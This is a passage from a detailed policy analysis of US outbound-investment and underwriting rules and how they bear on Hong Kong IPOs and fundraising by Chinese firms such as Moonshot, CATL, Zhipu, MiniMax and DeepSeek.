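The argument against the exception is strongest for new shares, because a company can spend money from an IPO as freely as money from a venture fund. Two of the benefits named in the order, prestige and easier financing, also come with a successful listing, particularly one run by well-known American banks. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told the Associated Press that capital can speed up military-relevant capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can." He was defending investment screening in general, not criticising the exception, but his reasoning applies to any purchase that sends money to the company.

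The exemption may also weaken the ban on private deals. Private investors from other countries are counting on a listing, which is worth more to them if American funds can buy their shares. A Chinese laboratory that can't raise American money privately also has a reason to list sooner. Moonshot had other reasons to list early, including its need for cash and the success of other Chinese AI listings, so its plans are not good evidence that the rule had this effect.

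A ban that covered IPOs but exempted later trading would be hard to make effective. An American fund could buy the shares on the first morning of trading from a Singaporean fund that had bought them in the offering. Expecting this, the Singaporean fund could order more shares than it wanted to keep. Moonshot would raise about as much money, and Americans would end up with about as many shares, at a slightly different price. A ban that seriously reduced American demand would have to include trading on the exchange, as the NS-CMIC List does, which would also affect index funds and ordinary savers.

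Proposals to stop American banks from underwriting such offerings would avoid some of this difficulty, since there are far fewer banks than investors. But they would conflict with Congress's decision to exempt underwriting in the COINS Act.

### How far the money was left alone

The Next Web's account of American policy was roughly right for the first two years of the chip controls. Washington restricted chips in October 2022, but the outbound investment rule took effect 27 months later. Moonshot was founded in between, and American venture investors could lawfully buy its shares for almost two years. The NS-CMIC List existed throughout that period but could not be applied to a private start-up.

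The claim has been wrong about private funding since January 2025. K2 brought Moonshot under the rule by July 2025 at the latest, and K3 probably made new American investment in the company's private rounds illegal. The named investors in its May 2026 round were all Chinese, as one would expect if the rule were working. But Beijing's reported limits on American money would produce the same result, so the list can't show which government kept Americans out.

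The Next Web is largely right about the Hong Kong offering. American funds may buy the shares and American banks may sell them, because the Treasury and Congress both deliberately left those activities open. The gap is therefore in the investment rule, not in export controls. The October proposal would tighten the ban on private deals but leave most of the gap in place.

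## CATL's 2025 listing and the role of American banks

The battery maker Contemporary Amperex Technology Co. (CATL) listed in Hong Kong in May 2025. Its listing raised the same legal question as Moonshot's, whether an American bank may sell shares there for a Chinese company that the US government regards as a threat. CATL is the harder case because the Pentagon had named it a Chinese military company four months before the sale. Two American banks led the listing anyway. A congressional committee later obtained their internal documents and concluded that the banks had broken no law.

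The two offerings are also about the same size. CATL raised around $5.2 billion, according to *Congress Questions Major Banks Over Investments in Chinese Battery Manufacturer CATL* (Miller, 2026). Its batteries are in about a third of the world's electric vehicles, according to prospectus figures in NTD's *Lawmakers Call Out US Banks for Backing Blacklisted Chinese Battery Maker*.

### The Pentagon's list

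Section 1260H of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2021 requires the Pentagon to list Chinese military companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. The Pentagon added CATL to the list on 7 January 2025, along with Tencent, one of Moonshot's investors.

A company belongs on the Section 1260H List if China's armed forces own or control it, if it acts for them, or if it contributes to "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of using civilian research and business to strengthen the military. The act defines contributors broadly, including companies that have research partnerships with China's industry ministry, companies that get government help through certain enterprise zones, and any others the secretary considers appropriate.

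The Pentagon can therefore list a company without showing that it has sold anything to the Chinese military. The Pentagon declined to tell The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business, why it had listed CATL. CATL called the designation an error and said it had never done any military business, according to Export Compliance Daily's *CATL Seeks Removal From US List of Chinese Military Firms* (2025).

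### Letters, a listing and subpoenas

On 17 April 2025, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, urged JPMorgan and Bank of America to withdraw from CATL's offering. The committee investigates the Chinese Communist Party's activities and recommends policy, but it can't make binding rules. Its *Letter to Jamie Dimon (CEO of JPMorgan Chase & Co.)* (2025) warned that CATL's batteries might soon power Chinese submarines and accused CATL's suppliers of links to forced labour in Xinjiang. CATL denied both claims.

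If JPMorgan would not withdraw, Moolenaar wanted answers to 21 questions, including whether the bank had tried to exclude American investors and whether it had cut its fee to please Beijing. He sent a similar letter to Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive. CATL's existing shares, which had traded in Shenzhen since 2018, fell the next day, according to Bloomberg Law's *CATL Shares Drop as House Panel Demands US Banks Quit Share Sale* (2025).

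The American banks stayed on CATL's Hong Kong listing, in which the company sold 135 million shares in May 2025. The share price rose 12.55% at the opening. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley also worked on the deal, according to The Wire China. Goldman Sachs and Bank of America, which both helped CATL, are now reportedly working for Moonshot.

On 23 July 2025 the House Select Committee on China subpoenaed JPMorgan and Bank of America for their records. It published its findings in *Bankrolling Beijing* on 21 May 2026. By then JPMorgan, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were working on a second CATL offering, which was to raise billions more and was reportedly open to American investors.

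### What the banks asked CATL

Both banks had sent CATL questionnaires asking whether it supplied the armed forces, whether any large customer or shareholder had links to them, and whether its products had military uses. CATL answered every question from JPMorgan with the same general denial and called the Pentagon's decision "clearly erroneous". It answered Bank of America only by referring back to a similar statement. JPMorgan's compliance team still had no objection to the deal under sanctions law.

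Bank of America also paid an outside firm to investigate. The firm found no explicit reference to cooperation between CATL and the Chinese military. However, its assessment of the Pentagon's decision relied largely on unnamed people who were not involved in that decision, including an Australian official and an academic in China. One source understood that a classified document supported the listing.

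The banks' checks on forced labour had similar weaknesses. JPMorgan asked for CATL's complete supplier audits, but CATL refused, citing confidentiality. Bank of America's team looked at a random sample of audit reports while at CATL's premises. CATL told the banks that one of its suppliers had cut all ties with a company in Xinjiang in mid-2022, but Bank of America's investigators found that the relationship was continuing in 2025.

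The House Select Committee on China used public records to add its own evidence of CATL's military ties. CATL owns 2.48% of a shipyard that builds naval vessels, and a CATL subsidiary posted a certificate registering it as a military equipment contractor. CATL's researchers have written more than 70 papers with seven universities at the centre of China's defence research. The committee conceded that none of its examples was decisive alone. Some are weak, because almost any Chinese manufacturer of CATL's size would do business with large state companies.

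The documents are good evidence that the banks accepted answers that did not address their questions. They are less convincing on whether CATL helps the Chinese military, because the Pentagon has not published its evidence.

Bank of America said its checks covered legal risk, regulatory risk and disclosure to investors, as Hong Kong's rules for sponsors require. The committee wanted the bank to do more. A sponsor can meet Hong Kong's rules by making sure that the prospectus discloses an American blacklist, without deciding whether the blacklist is right.

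Even a determined sponsor would have trouble investigating a Chinese company. The committee cites Chinese laws on state secrets, espionage and data, and a 2023 raid on the American investigations firm Mintz Group. In March 2026 China adopted regulations that let authorities act against people who unlawfully gather information about supply chains. Moonshot's sponsors may have the same trouble if they try to verify independently where the company's chips came from.

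### Why no law applied

The Section 1260H List identifies companies but does not impose sanctions on them. Congress has barred the Pentagon from buying from them, and their presence on the list may embarrass their business partners. But no statute forbids an American bank from underwriting their shares.

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (UFLPA) lets American customs officers block goods from Xinjiang, or from companies on a list kept under the act, unless the importer proves that they were made without forced labour. It too does not restrict financial services, so an American bank can sell a company's shares even while customs officers block its products.

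The Next Web is correct that export controls, as worded, do not cover underwriting in Hong Kong. CATL's case supports the broader claim that an American bank could lawfully lead a $5 billion offering even after the Pentagon had linked the company to China's military. The outbound investment rule would not have prevented it either, since it does not restrict underwriting for a fee. NTD's *Pentagon Pressed to Add to China Blacklist as NDAA Shifts Focus* notes that the COINS Act would not have stopped JPMorgan from underwriting CATL's shares.

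Americans may not trade the shares of companies on the NS-CMIC List, which is the closest the United States comes to a ban on underwriting. A bank that buys new shares from one of these companies and resells them would break the trading ban. A bank that only advises the company, or finds foreign buyers for a fee, has a better argument that it neither buys nor sells. The committee wants the Treasury to "clarify" that such work is illegal, which suggests that the current rules are unclear. CATL was not on the list, so its banks did not have to resolve this question.

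### Morgan Stanley and Zijin Gold

The committee's second case was Zijin Mining, a Chinese state-controlled gold miner. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security put Zijin and several of its Xinjiang subsidiaries on the UFLPA list. Zijin then moved eight overseas mines into a new company, Zijin Gold, which raised about $3.2 billion in Hong Kong that September. Morgan Stanley was one of the offering's two sponsors.

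Morgan Stanley's staff told senior executives about the listing in April 2025, who approved the deal. According to internal slides, the designation covered only the parent and four subsidiaries, and it restricted imports but not investment. Morgan Stanley told the committee that all the money would go to Zijin Gold, which would own no mines in China, and that none of the eight mines would export to the United States. As with SenseTime, it mattered which company in the group the government had named.

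Morgan Stanley estimated its fees at $15.5 million to $23.1 million, or between 0.5% and 0.7% of the money Zijin Gold raised. A bank that earned the same share of a $5 billion Moonshot sale would receive roughly $24 million to $36 million. JPMorgan and Bank of America refused to tell the committee what CATL had paid them.

Such sums are small for a Wall Street bank, so the prospect of further work may matter more. Morgan Stanley's relationship with Zijin Mining went back to at least 2015, and CATL hired its banks again within about a year.

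### The replies

JPMorgan told Fox News that CATL had lawful partnerships with American companies, including large carmakers, and that its technology would strengthen American manufacturing. The bank also argued that the Pentagon's designation mainly concerns military purchasing. Bank of America said it had obeyed the law, made appropriate checks and shared "significant detail" with the committee. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, had defended the deal in May 2025. "If we thought it was wrong, we wouldn't do it," he told Bloomberg Television, adding that the government had not imposed sanctions on CATL.

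The banks can reasonably point to Ford, which is building a $3 billion battery plant in Michigan with technology licensed from CATL. If an American carmaker may pay CATL for its technology, it is not obvious why an American bank should refuse to sell CATL's shares. One possible reason is that Ford gets a factory in Michigan for its money, whereas CATL can spend the proceeds of a share sale on anything its prospectus allows.

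CATL called the committee's claims either false or based on misunderstandings, according to Evlithium's *CATL Rejects Allegations in U.S. Congressional Report, Calls Claims 'Untrue'* (2026), an account on a battery seller's website. The committee had criticised CATL for promising its banks "necessary legal action" against the designation, then taking none and making only two trips to lobby the Pentagon. CATL replied that it had asked the American government to reconsider. The account does not date that request, so CATL may have made it only after the committee's criticism.

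### Three recommendations

The committee's main proposal is that Congress ban American financial institutions and their overseas affiliates from raising capital for blacklisted companies from China and other adversary countries. The ban would apply on any exchange, in any currency, and even if the company sold no shares to Americans. It would cover companies on any of five lists:

- the NS-CMIC List
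- the Treasury's main sanctions list
- the UFLPA's list
- BIS's Entity List
- the Section 1260H List

It would also cover companies that the government had otherwise designated as linked to China's military, military-civil fusion or serious human rights abuses.

The committee also wants Congress to have the Treasury extend the NS-CMIC restrictions to underwriting, sponsoring and arranging share sales. This would affect far fewer companies, because the Treasury had not updated the NS-CMIC list since 2021, according to lawmakers in May 2026 (NTD, *Bill Aims to Keep US Investors Away From Blacklisted CCP Officials*).

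The NS-CMIC proposal refers only to "U.S. persons". That term might not cover Morgan Stanley Asia Limited, the Hong Kong company that sponsored Zijin Gold, though it would cover the company's American employees. The main proposal avoids this problem by naming overseas affiliates.

Finally, the committee asks the Treasury to put CATL and its relevant subsidiaries on the NS-CMIC List. The Treasury could do this under its existing powers.

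### What Congress has done

No bill to ban the underwriting itself appears to have been introduced since the committee published its findings. The closest proposals concern the NS-CMIC List, and all of them came before the findings were published.

In January 2026 Representative Scott Perry introduced the *Divesting from Communist China's Military Act of 2026*, and Senator Rick Scott introduced a Senate version. Both bills would require the Treasury to add every company on the Section 1260H List to the NS-CMIC List, and Perry's sets a deadline of 90 days after the Pentagon identifies the company. This would put CATL under the share-trading ban, but the uncertainty about underwriters would remain unless the Treasury also adopted the committee's second recommendation.

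Scott introduced another bill on 20 May, the day before the committee's publication. It would require the Treasury to add certain foreign persons to the NS-CMIC List, and the Senate sent it to the Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 4581 (119th)* (2026). All these bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

Such bills could now affect more companies. On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added 65 entities to the Section 1260H List, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Sen. Rick Scott Call on SEC to Restrict Capital Flows*. Moolenaar and Scott asked the SEC to put a warning on the shares of listed companies of concern, and to suspend trading in those on an American sanctions list. The SEC regulates American markets, so these steps would have little effect on an offering in Hong Kong.

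### What the ban would mean for Moonshot

The committee's proposed ban would not stop American banks from working for Moonshot today, because Moonshot appears to be on none of the five lists. The White House's accusation that Moonshot copied Anthropic's model would not trigger the ban either, because the proposal's extra category covers military links and human rights abuses, but not distillation or the purchase of restricted chips.

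The ban would, however, let BIS use the Entity List, an export control, to interrupt a share sale. Officials have discussed adding Moonshot to the list, which under the committee's proposal would force Goldman Sachs and Bank of America to leave the offering.

The Pentagon could also trigger the ban, and its criteria are broad enough that it would have some evidence to cite against Moonshot. China Mobile is one of Moonshot's investors, and its parent is on the Pentagon's list. The committee counted CATL's joint research institute with China Mobile as evidence against CATL, so it would presumably object to China Mobile's stake in Moonshot.

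All this is unlikely to affect the IPO, because Congress would have to write and pass a law, and an agency would have to blacklist the company, within a few months.

Another proposal would reach Moonshot even if neither the Pentagon nor BIS blacklisted it. On 26 February 2026 Moolenaar and six other Republican lawmakers asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to use the COINS Act against IPO underwriting. They argued that Americans should not help with public offerings in any Chinese sector where direct investment is illegal (House Select Committee on China, 2026). AI is one of those sectors, so under that principle an American bank could not sell Moonshot's shares.

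The lawmakers relied on section 809 of the act, which they described as giving the administration power over "any other transaction" that helps an adversary's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. But the act exempts underwriting services. The Treasury would have to explain why its general power overrides that specific exemption, and a bank would have good grounds to challenge that reasoning. When the Treasury proposed new regulations in October, it took up another request in the letter, to restrict investment in biotechnology.

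### Whether other banks could do the work

A ban on American banks would have little effect if other banks could replace them. Two of Moonshot's three reported sponsors, CICC and Deutsche Bank, are not American, and the committee's main proposal would not cover them. CICC could also lead the sale of the shares.

SenseTime's offering, in which HSBC was the only Western bank, is some evidence that a Chinese AI company can go public without American banks. But state-backed investors bought most of the shares, so it did not show that Chinese banks could sell a large offering to institutional investors around the world.

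The fees CATL paid support the same conclusion as SenseTime's sale. In his letters, Moolenaar called the fees unusually low and said American banks had pursued the deal aggressively. If the banks competed that hard, they probably knew CATL could hire others.

There is no example of American banks having to leave an offering as large as Moonshot's. These banks have long relationships with international funds, and Moolenaar argues that they also give a company "legitimacy and credibility". If he is right, Moonshot might still sell its shares without them, but at a lower price. If the price were 5% lower, for example, the same shares would raise $4.75 billion instead of $5 billion. Losing $250 million would matter, but it would hardly stop a company that raised $3.5 billion privately in July.

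Moonshot could also rely more on the second listing in Shanghai that Ruberry reported it was considering. The committee's ban would formally apply there too, but Moonshot would have little need for American banks.

### Pressure on the banks

As of early December 2026, lawmakers do not appear to have written publicly to Moonshot's banks. But on 25 August, about a week before news of Moonshot's filing, Moolenaar called on JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley to abandon another Hong Kong IPO, that of Shein, a fast-fashion company founded in China. IANS's *US lawmaker targets banks over Shein IPO* (2026) reported that he objected to alleged forced labour in Shein's supply chain.

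Shein hoped to raise up to about $1.8 billion and already had enough orders for its shares, according to China Money Network's *House China Committee Chair Urges Wall Street Banks to Withdraw from Shein* (2026). Trading was due to begin on 1 September. A bank that withdrew so late would have angered its client without necessarily stopping the sale.

Pressure from the committee has worked on at least one company. The Wire China reported that Duke Energy, an American power company, shut down a CATL battery system at a Marine Corps base after the committee pressed it to. The banks had more to gain by staying, and they took part in CATL's second offering despite the letters and subpoenas.

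## How Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek raised their money

Three of Moonshot's Chinese rivals raised billions of dollars in 2026, with very different amounts of Western help. Zhipu went public through Chinese banks and barred American buyers from its IPO. MiniMax let American institutions buy shares in its IPO and reportedly used two Wall Street banks. DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion privately from its founder, Chinese companies and the state. Their fundraising is the closest available test of what Moonshot would lose if Washington cut off its access to Western capital.

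### Zhipu's IPO

The Beijing company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has roots in Tsinghua University and develops the GLM family of language models. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put ten Zhipu companies on the Entity List, saying that their AI research helped modernise China's military, according to Yicai's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist*. The listing did not bar anyone from investing in Zhipu, and the company expected it to have little effect on its business.

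Zhipu gave prospective investors the same assessment before its IPO, and told them that from 2022 to mid-2025 it had not relied on any item subject to American export controls. But it also warned that it depended on other companies for computing power. Export controls did not cover rented processors in those years, so Zhipu's statement could be true even if its suppliers used Nvidia chips. In its assessment, Zhipu also assumed that Washington would not widen the restrictions, but BIS did so in November 2026 with its rule on remote access.

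On 19 December 2025, Zhipu issued a notice under its registered name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, naming CICC as its only sponsor. The overall coordinators were CICC and four other Chinese firms: Huatai, BOCOM International, Guotai Junan and China Merchants Securities. The notice also ruled out sales to US persons, as defined in the outbound investment rule.

Four days later, the Treasury confirmed that its exception for listed shares can cover IPO purchases. Zhipu may have excluded Americans because the law was still unclear when it drafted its terms, but being on the Entity List also gave it reason to be cautious.

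Zhipu listed on 8 January 2026, after selling 37.4 million shares at HK$116.20 each for HK$4.35 billion (about $558 million). Eleven cornerstone investors bought more than HK$2.98 billion of the shares, or 69%, according to Linklaters (2026), a law firm that advised Zhipu. These investors included Taikang Life Insurance, GF Fund Management, the investment firm Hillhouse and JSC International Investment Fund, according to Pandaily's *Zhipu AI Launches Hong Kong IPO With HK$3 Billion in Cornerstone Commitments*. Yicai's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* reports that the shares offered to international investors were more than 15 times oversubscribed.

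In February, Zhipu issued another 5.6 million shares under an over-allotment option. That took the total to HK$5 billion, or about $640 million, and Zhipu kept HK$4.9 billion after costs.

### Zhipu's second sale

By the end of June, Zhipu had spent 94% of the money from its IPO, including all HK$3.4 billion set aside for model research, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Completion of Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026). On 8 July, the company began a placing, a quick sale of new shares to selected investors. It sold 19.78 million shares at HK$1,588 each, nearly 14 times the IPO price, and completed the sale on 13 July.

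In the July placing, Zhipu sold 4.25% of the company for HK$31.4 billion, or about $4 billion. That was more than six times the HK$5 billion it had raised by selling 9.7% in its IPO, including the over-allotment. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm that worked on both deals, calls the placing the first follow-on share sale by a company devoted to large language models.

American institutions could buy this time because Zhipu offered the shares under Rule 144A, which allows companies to sell unregistered securities to large institutions in the United States. The Treasury's exception also covers such follow-on sales. The sale was far larger than Zhipu's fairly small IPO six months earlier, which was not open to Americans.

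Zhipu plans to spend 55% of the money it raised in July on research, including buying and renting computing power and repaying loans it took out to reserve computing power. Another 15% is for acquisitions and expanding the business, and the remaining 30% for working capital and general purposes.

Zhipu paid about HK$36 million in commission and expenses on the sale, or 0.1% of the money raised. Its IPO cost about 2%, though an IPO requires much more work. Even so, raising $4 billion for less than $5 million suggests that Zhipu isn't short of banks willing to help it.

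### MiniMax's listing and its July fundraising

MiniMax, based in Shanghai, makes models for text, video, speech and music. Its parent company is in the Cayman Islands, so it listed through the kind of offshore structure that Moonshot began to dismantle a few months later.

MiniMax had planned to sell 25.4 million shares, according to its notice of the *Global Offering*, but sold 29.2 million. It priced them at HK$165, the top of its range, and raised HK$4.82 billion ($619 million), according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax Group raises $619m in Hong Kong IPO*. Its shares began trading on 9 January, a day after Zhipu's.

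Fourteen cornerstone investors bought HK$2.7 billion of the shares, or 56%, according to Yicai's *MiniMax's Stock Doubles in Value as Chinese AI Startup Debuts*. They came from a wider range of places than Zhipu's known buyers. The Star's *Alibaba, Abu Dhabi back AI startup MiniMax’s IPO* (2026) names Alibaba, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and South Korea's Mirae Asset. The British fund manager Baillie Gifford and the Singaporean sovereign wealth fund GIC also took part, according to people cited in TMTPost's *Baillie Gifford, Singapore’s GIC Join MiniMax’s $619 Million Hong Kong IPO* (2026).

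MiniMax used Rule 144A for its IPO, so American institutions could take part from the start, according to Davis Polk's *MiniMax Group HK$4.8 billion IPO*. AI CERTs, a training company's website and not the strongest source for this, lists CICC and the Swiss bank UBS as sponsors, with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley as coordinators. There is better evidence for MiniMax's next fundraising, in July, where Maples Group, a law firm that advised the company, names Morgan Stanley and UBS as the lead managers.

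Morgan Stanley helped MiniMax raise $2 billion two months before Moonshot's offering, so Moonshot's use of Western banks may be less revealing than The Next Web suggests. MiniMax sold HK$9.54 billion of new shares and HK$6.5 billion of interest-free bonds that can convert into shares, according to The Standard's *China's MiniMax seeks to raise total HK$16.04 billion* (2026). It plans to spend 80% of the money on AI infrastructure and model research, including new AI processors, according to Caixin's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Raises HK$16 Billion From Equity, Convertible Bond Sale* (2026).

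The January IPOs allow a rough comparison. Zhipu had no American banks or buyers and still raised 90% as much as MiniMax. But investors wanted MiniMax's shares more. Institutions sought over 70 times the shares left after the cornerstone investors took theirs, and MiniMax's price rose 103% on the first day, while Zhipu's rose about 12%.

American demand may have contributed to this, but so may MiniMax's foreign business, which brought in more than 70% of its revenue in 2025. Both offerings were also small. They show that a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List can raise half a billion dollars without American investors, but not whether it could raise $5 billion that way in a single offering.

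### Whether $5 billion is several times as much

The Next Web reported that Zhipu had sought $560 million and MiniMax up to $539 million. Zhipu raised close to that amount before the over-allotment, and MiniMax raised about $80 million more than its reported maximum. Together they raised about $1.26 billion, including Zhipu's over-allotment shares. Moonshot's $5 billion would be about four times that total, so the article's "several times" is right for the IPOs.

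But the comparison leaves out the July sales, which the two companies completed well before the article appeared. Zhipu and MiniMax have raised about HK$57 billion ($7.3 billion) in Hong Kong since January, counting the convertible bonds. Moonshot's offering would be about two-thirds of that. Including the July sales would strengthen the article's case, because Chinese laboratories had raised far more through the exchange than it reported.

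### Revenue, losses and share prices

Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax earns nearly enough from customers to pay for its research. *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* puts Zhipu's 2025 revenue at 724 million yuan (about $106 million) and its adjusted loss at 3.18 billion yuan. MiniMax had revenue of $79 million and lost about $250 million.

Zhipu and MiniMax both grew quickly in the first half of 2026. Zhipu's revenue rose 400% from a year earlier to 953.9 million yuan, and its net loss narrowed from 2.4 billion to 2 billion yuan, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026). MiniMax's revenue rose 283% to $116.6 million, while its adjusted loss more than doubled. Anthropic was earning at an annual rate of more than $65 billion by the end of July. Chinese laboratories therefore depend much more on investors, and losing some could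 hurt them more than it would an American company.

The Next Web gives older figures from the two prospectuses, including a $512 million loss for MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025, about twice the full-year loss in Gu and colleagues' article. The difference probably comes from non-cash accounting charges, which companies often record when the value of their early investors' shares rises. Adjusted losses exclude these charges.

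Zhipu's market value briefly passed HK$1 trillion in June, which is about HK$2,240 a share. By the end of August the shares had lost nearly half of their value, so the price was probably around HK$1,200. That was still about ten times the IPO price, but investors who bought in July had lost roughly a quarter of their money.

MiniMax's shares closed at HK$335 on their first day. On 9 July they fell 18%, as the six-month ban on sales by early holders ended. They fell another 9.8% the next day, to HK$268.60, after the company announced its new fundraising (Liu (2026), in *MiniMax Sinks for Second Day*). That left them 63% above the IPO price but a fifth below their first-day close.

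The market was weaker when Moonshot filed in September than when its rivals raised money in July. If its rivals' shares fall further, Moonshot could get a lower price for its own, which could cost it more than losing American buyers.

### DeepSeek's private round

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, took no outside money before 2026. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who also runs the hedge fund High-Flyer, had paid for the laboratory himself. In June it raised $7.4 billion at a valuation of more than $50 billion, the largest first round by any Chinese start-up, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s $7.4bn raise is one symptom of China’s AI cash surge* (2026).

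Liang put in 20 billion yuan, almost $3 billion, or about 40% of the total. The other investors received very different terms, according to Gordon's summary of an account by The Information. Tencent, the online retailer JD.com and CATL agreed not to sell their shares for five years and received no voting rights. The state-owned National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund invested directly, with voting rights and no such restriction on selling.

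Several market participants told Gu and colleagues in May that DeepSeek's round was closed to foreign investors. DeepSeek raised more than Moonshot hopes to raise in its IPO, without listing and apparently without foreign shareholders.

There are two explanations for why Liang changed his mind. The Information, as recounted by The Next Web, attributes the change to Anthropic's April preview of Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws. Liang concluded that DeepSeek would need far more data and computing power to match it.

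The other explanation is that DeepSeek wanted to keep its staff. Rivals had been recruiting its researchers with stock options, which are easier to value at a company with a recent share price. A funding round sets such a price, and a venture capital investor told Gu and colleagues that the round had two purposes, keeping staff and paying for better models. A much smaller round would have set a price, so the size of this one suggests that the cost of computing mattered too.

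CATL's part in the round shows how hard it is to separate Chinese money from foreign money. Nothing suggests that CATL passed the proceeds of its 2025 Hong Kong offering to DeepSeek, but a company that raises cash for its factories can more easily afford to invest elsewhere. Tencent and JD.com also have foreign shareholders.

DeepSeek was reportedly seeking more money in July, at a valuation of up to $71 billion. It plans to list in Shanghai as early as the second quarter of 2027.

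### What the records show about the buyers

Public records identify the sources of only a small part of Zhipu's and MiniMax's funding. Hong Kong prospectuses name cornerstone investors, who put about HK$5.7 billion into the two IPOs, about a tenth of the HK$57 billion the companies have raised since January.

Much less is public about the July sales. Zhipu disclosed only that it had sold to at least six independent buyers, none of whom became a substantial shareholder. The 20 largest buyers took about 80% of the shares, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Standard's *Zhipu AI and other major tech firms raise HK$68 billion* (2026). That works out to an average of about $160 million each. The account doesn't name the buyers, but says they included sovereign wealth funds, existing shareholders and long-only funds, which buy shares to hold and don't bet on falling prices.

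American institutions were allowed to buy, but that doesn't mean any did. These disclosures don't give enough information to calculate the American share of the money.

The best-known estimate for the industry, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is that American investors took part in 17% of investment deals in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021. Those deals accounted for 37% of all the money invested, but that figure includes money from non-American investors in the same deals, so the American share was smaller. The data also predate the chip controls, the outbound investment rule and Beijing's reported limits on American money.

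More recent evidence suggests that Americans play a smaller role in private funding. Gu and colleagues report that most new money for private investment in China comes from state-backed funds that invest in yuan. Jerry Bai of the investment firm Glory Ventures told them that institutions investing in dollars had recently begun to look at China again. Some of these institutions may be American, but the Treasury's rule would keep American investors out of most private deals with leading laboratories.

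### Whether Chinese money could replace American money

The three companies compare as follows.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sale in 2026 | IPO, $640 million | IPO, $619 million | private round, $7.4 billion |
| Second sale | placing, $4 billion | shares and bonds, $2 billion | reportedly in talks in July |
| American buyers | barred from the IPO, institutions allowed in July | institutions allowed in the IPO | reportedly no foreigners |
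| American banks | none in the IPO | reportedly two in the IPO, one in July | no public offering |

The Bamboo Works' *Moonshot aims for meteoric valuation with a $3 billion Hong Kong IPO* argues that restrictions on investment by Western institutions hold Chinese laboratories back by forcing them to rely on a "much smaller pool of domestic capital" from local funds, the state and large technology companies. American laboratories do raise more. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, more than 16 times DeepSeek's record round. But OpenAI has far more revenue, so Chinese laboratories would probably raise less even if no government restricted investment.

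Gu and colleagues also give some reason to doubt that there is enough Chinese money for everyone. A partner at the consultancy Bain told them that fund managers in China were seeking about 2.5 times as much money as their investors could supply. The ten largest managers raised about 80% of the money in 2025, up from about 30% in 2022. A famous laboratory can probably still find backers, but a less established one may not.

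The Next Web argued in June that American pressure was increasing Chinese investment, since each new restriction gave China another reason to spend. DeepSeek's round is good evidence that domestic investors will finance a leading laboratory on a large scale, but weaker evidence that American policy caused them to, because a better American model and competition for staff would have pushed Liang to raise money anyway. If restrictions do attract Chinese money, closing the gap in controls on capital would achieve less than The Next Web's September article implies.

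Mainland China's stock markets could supply some of the money too. The memory chip maker CXMT raised $8 billion in Shanghai in July, Gordon reports, which is more than Moonshot wants from Hong Kong. In June, Zhipu announced plans to raise 15 billion yuan (about $2.2 billion) in Shanghai, according to The Bamboo Works' *Knowledge Atlas* (2026). But before CXMT's offering, Gu and colleagues warned that an offering that large could drain money from the rest of the market. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot may all be trying to sell shares in Shanghai within months of each other.

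Any one of the leading laboratories could therefore probably replace American money, but it would probably be harder for all of them to do so at once. DeepSeek is also an unusual example, because few founders can invest $3 billion of their own money. Without Liang's contribution, the round would have raised about $4.5 billion.

Moonshot could also raise money from investors outside the US and China. If Washington barred only American investors, funds like the Asian, Gulf and British ones that bought MiniMax's shares could still buy Moonshot's, and the company would have less need to turn to the Chinese state. To exclude those funds too, other governments would have to adopt similar rules, or Beijing would have to keep foreigners out of the IPO, as DeepSeek reportedly kept them out of its private round.
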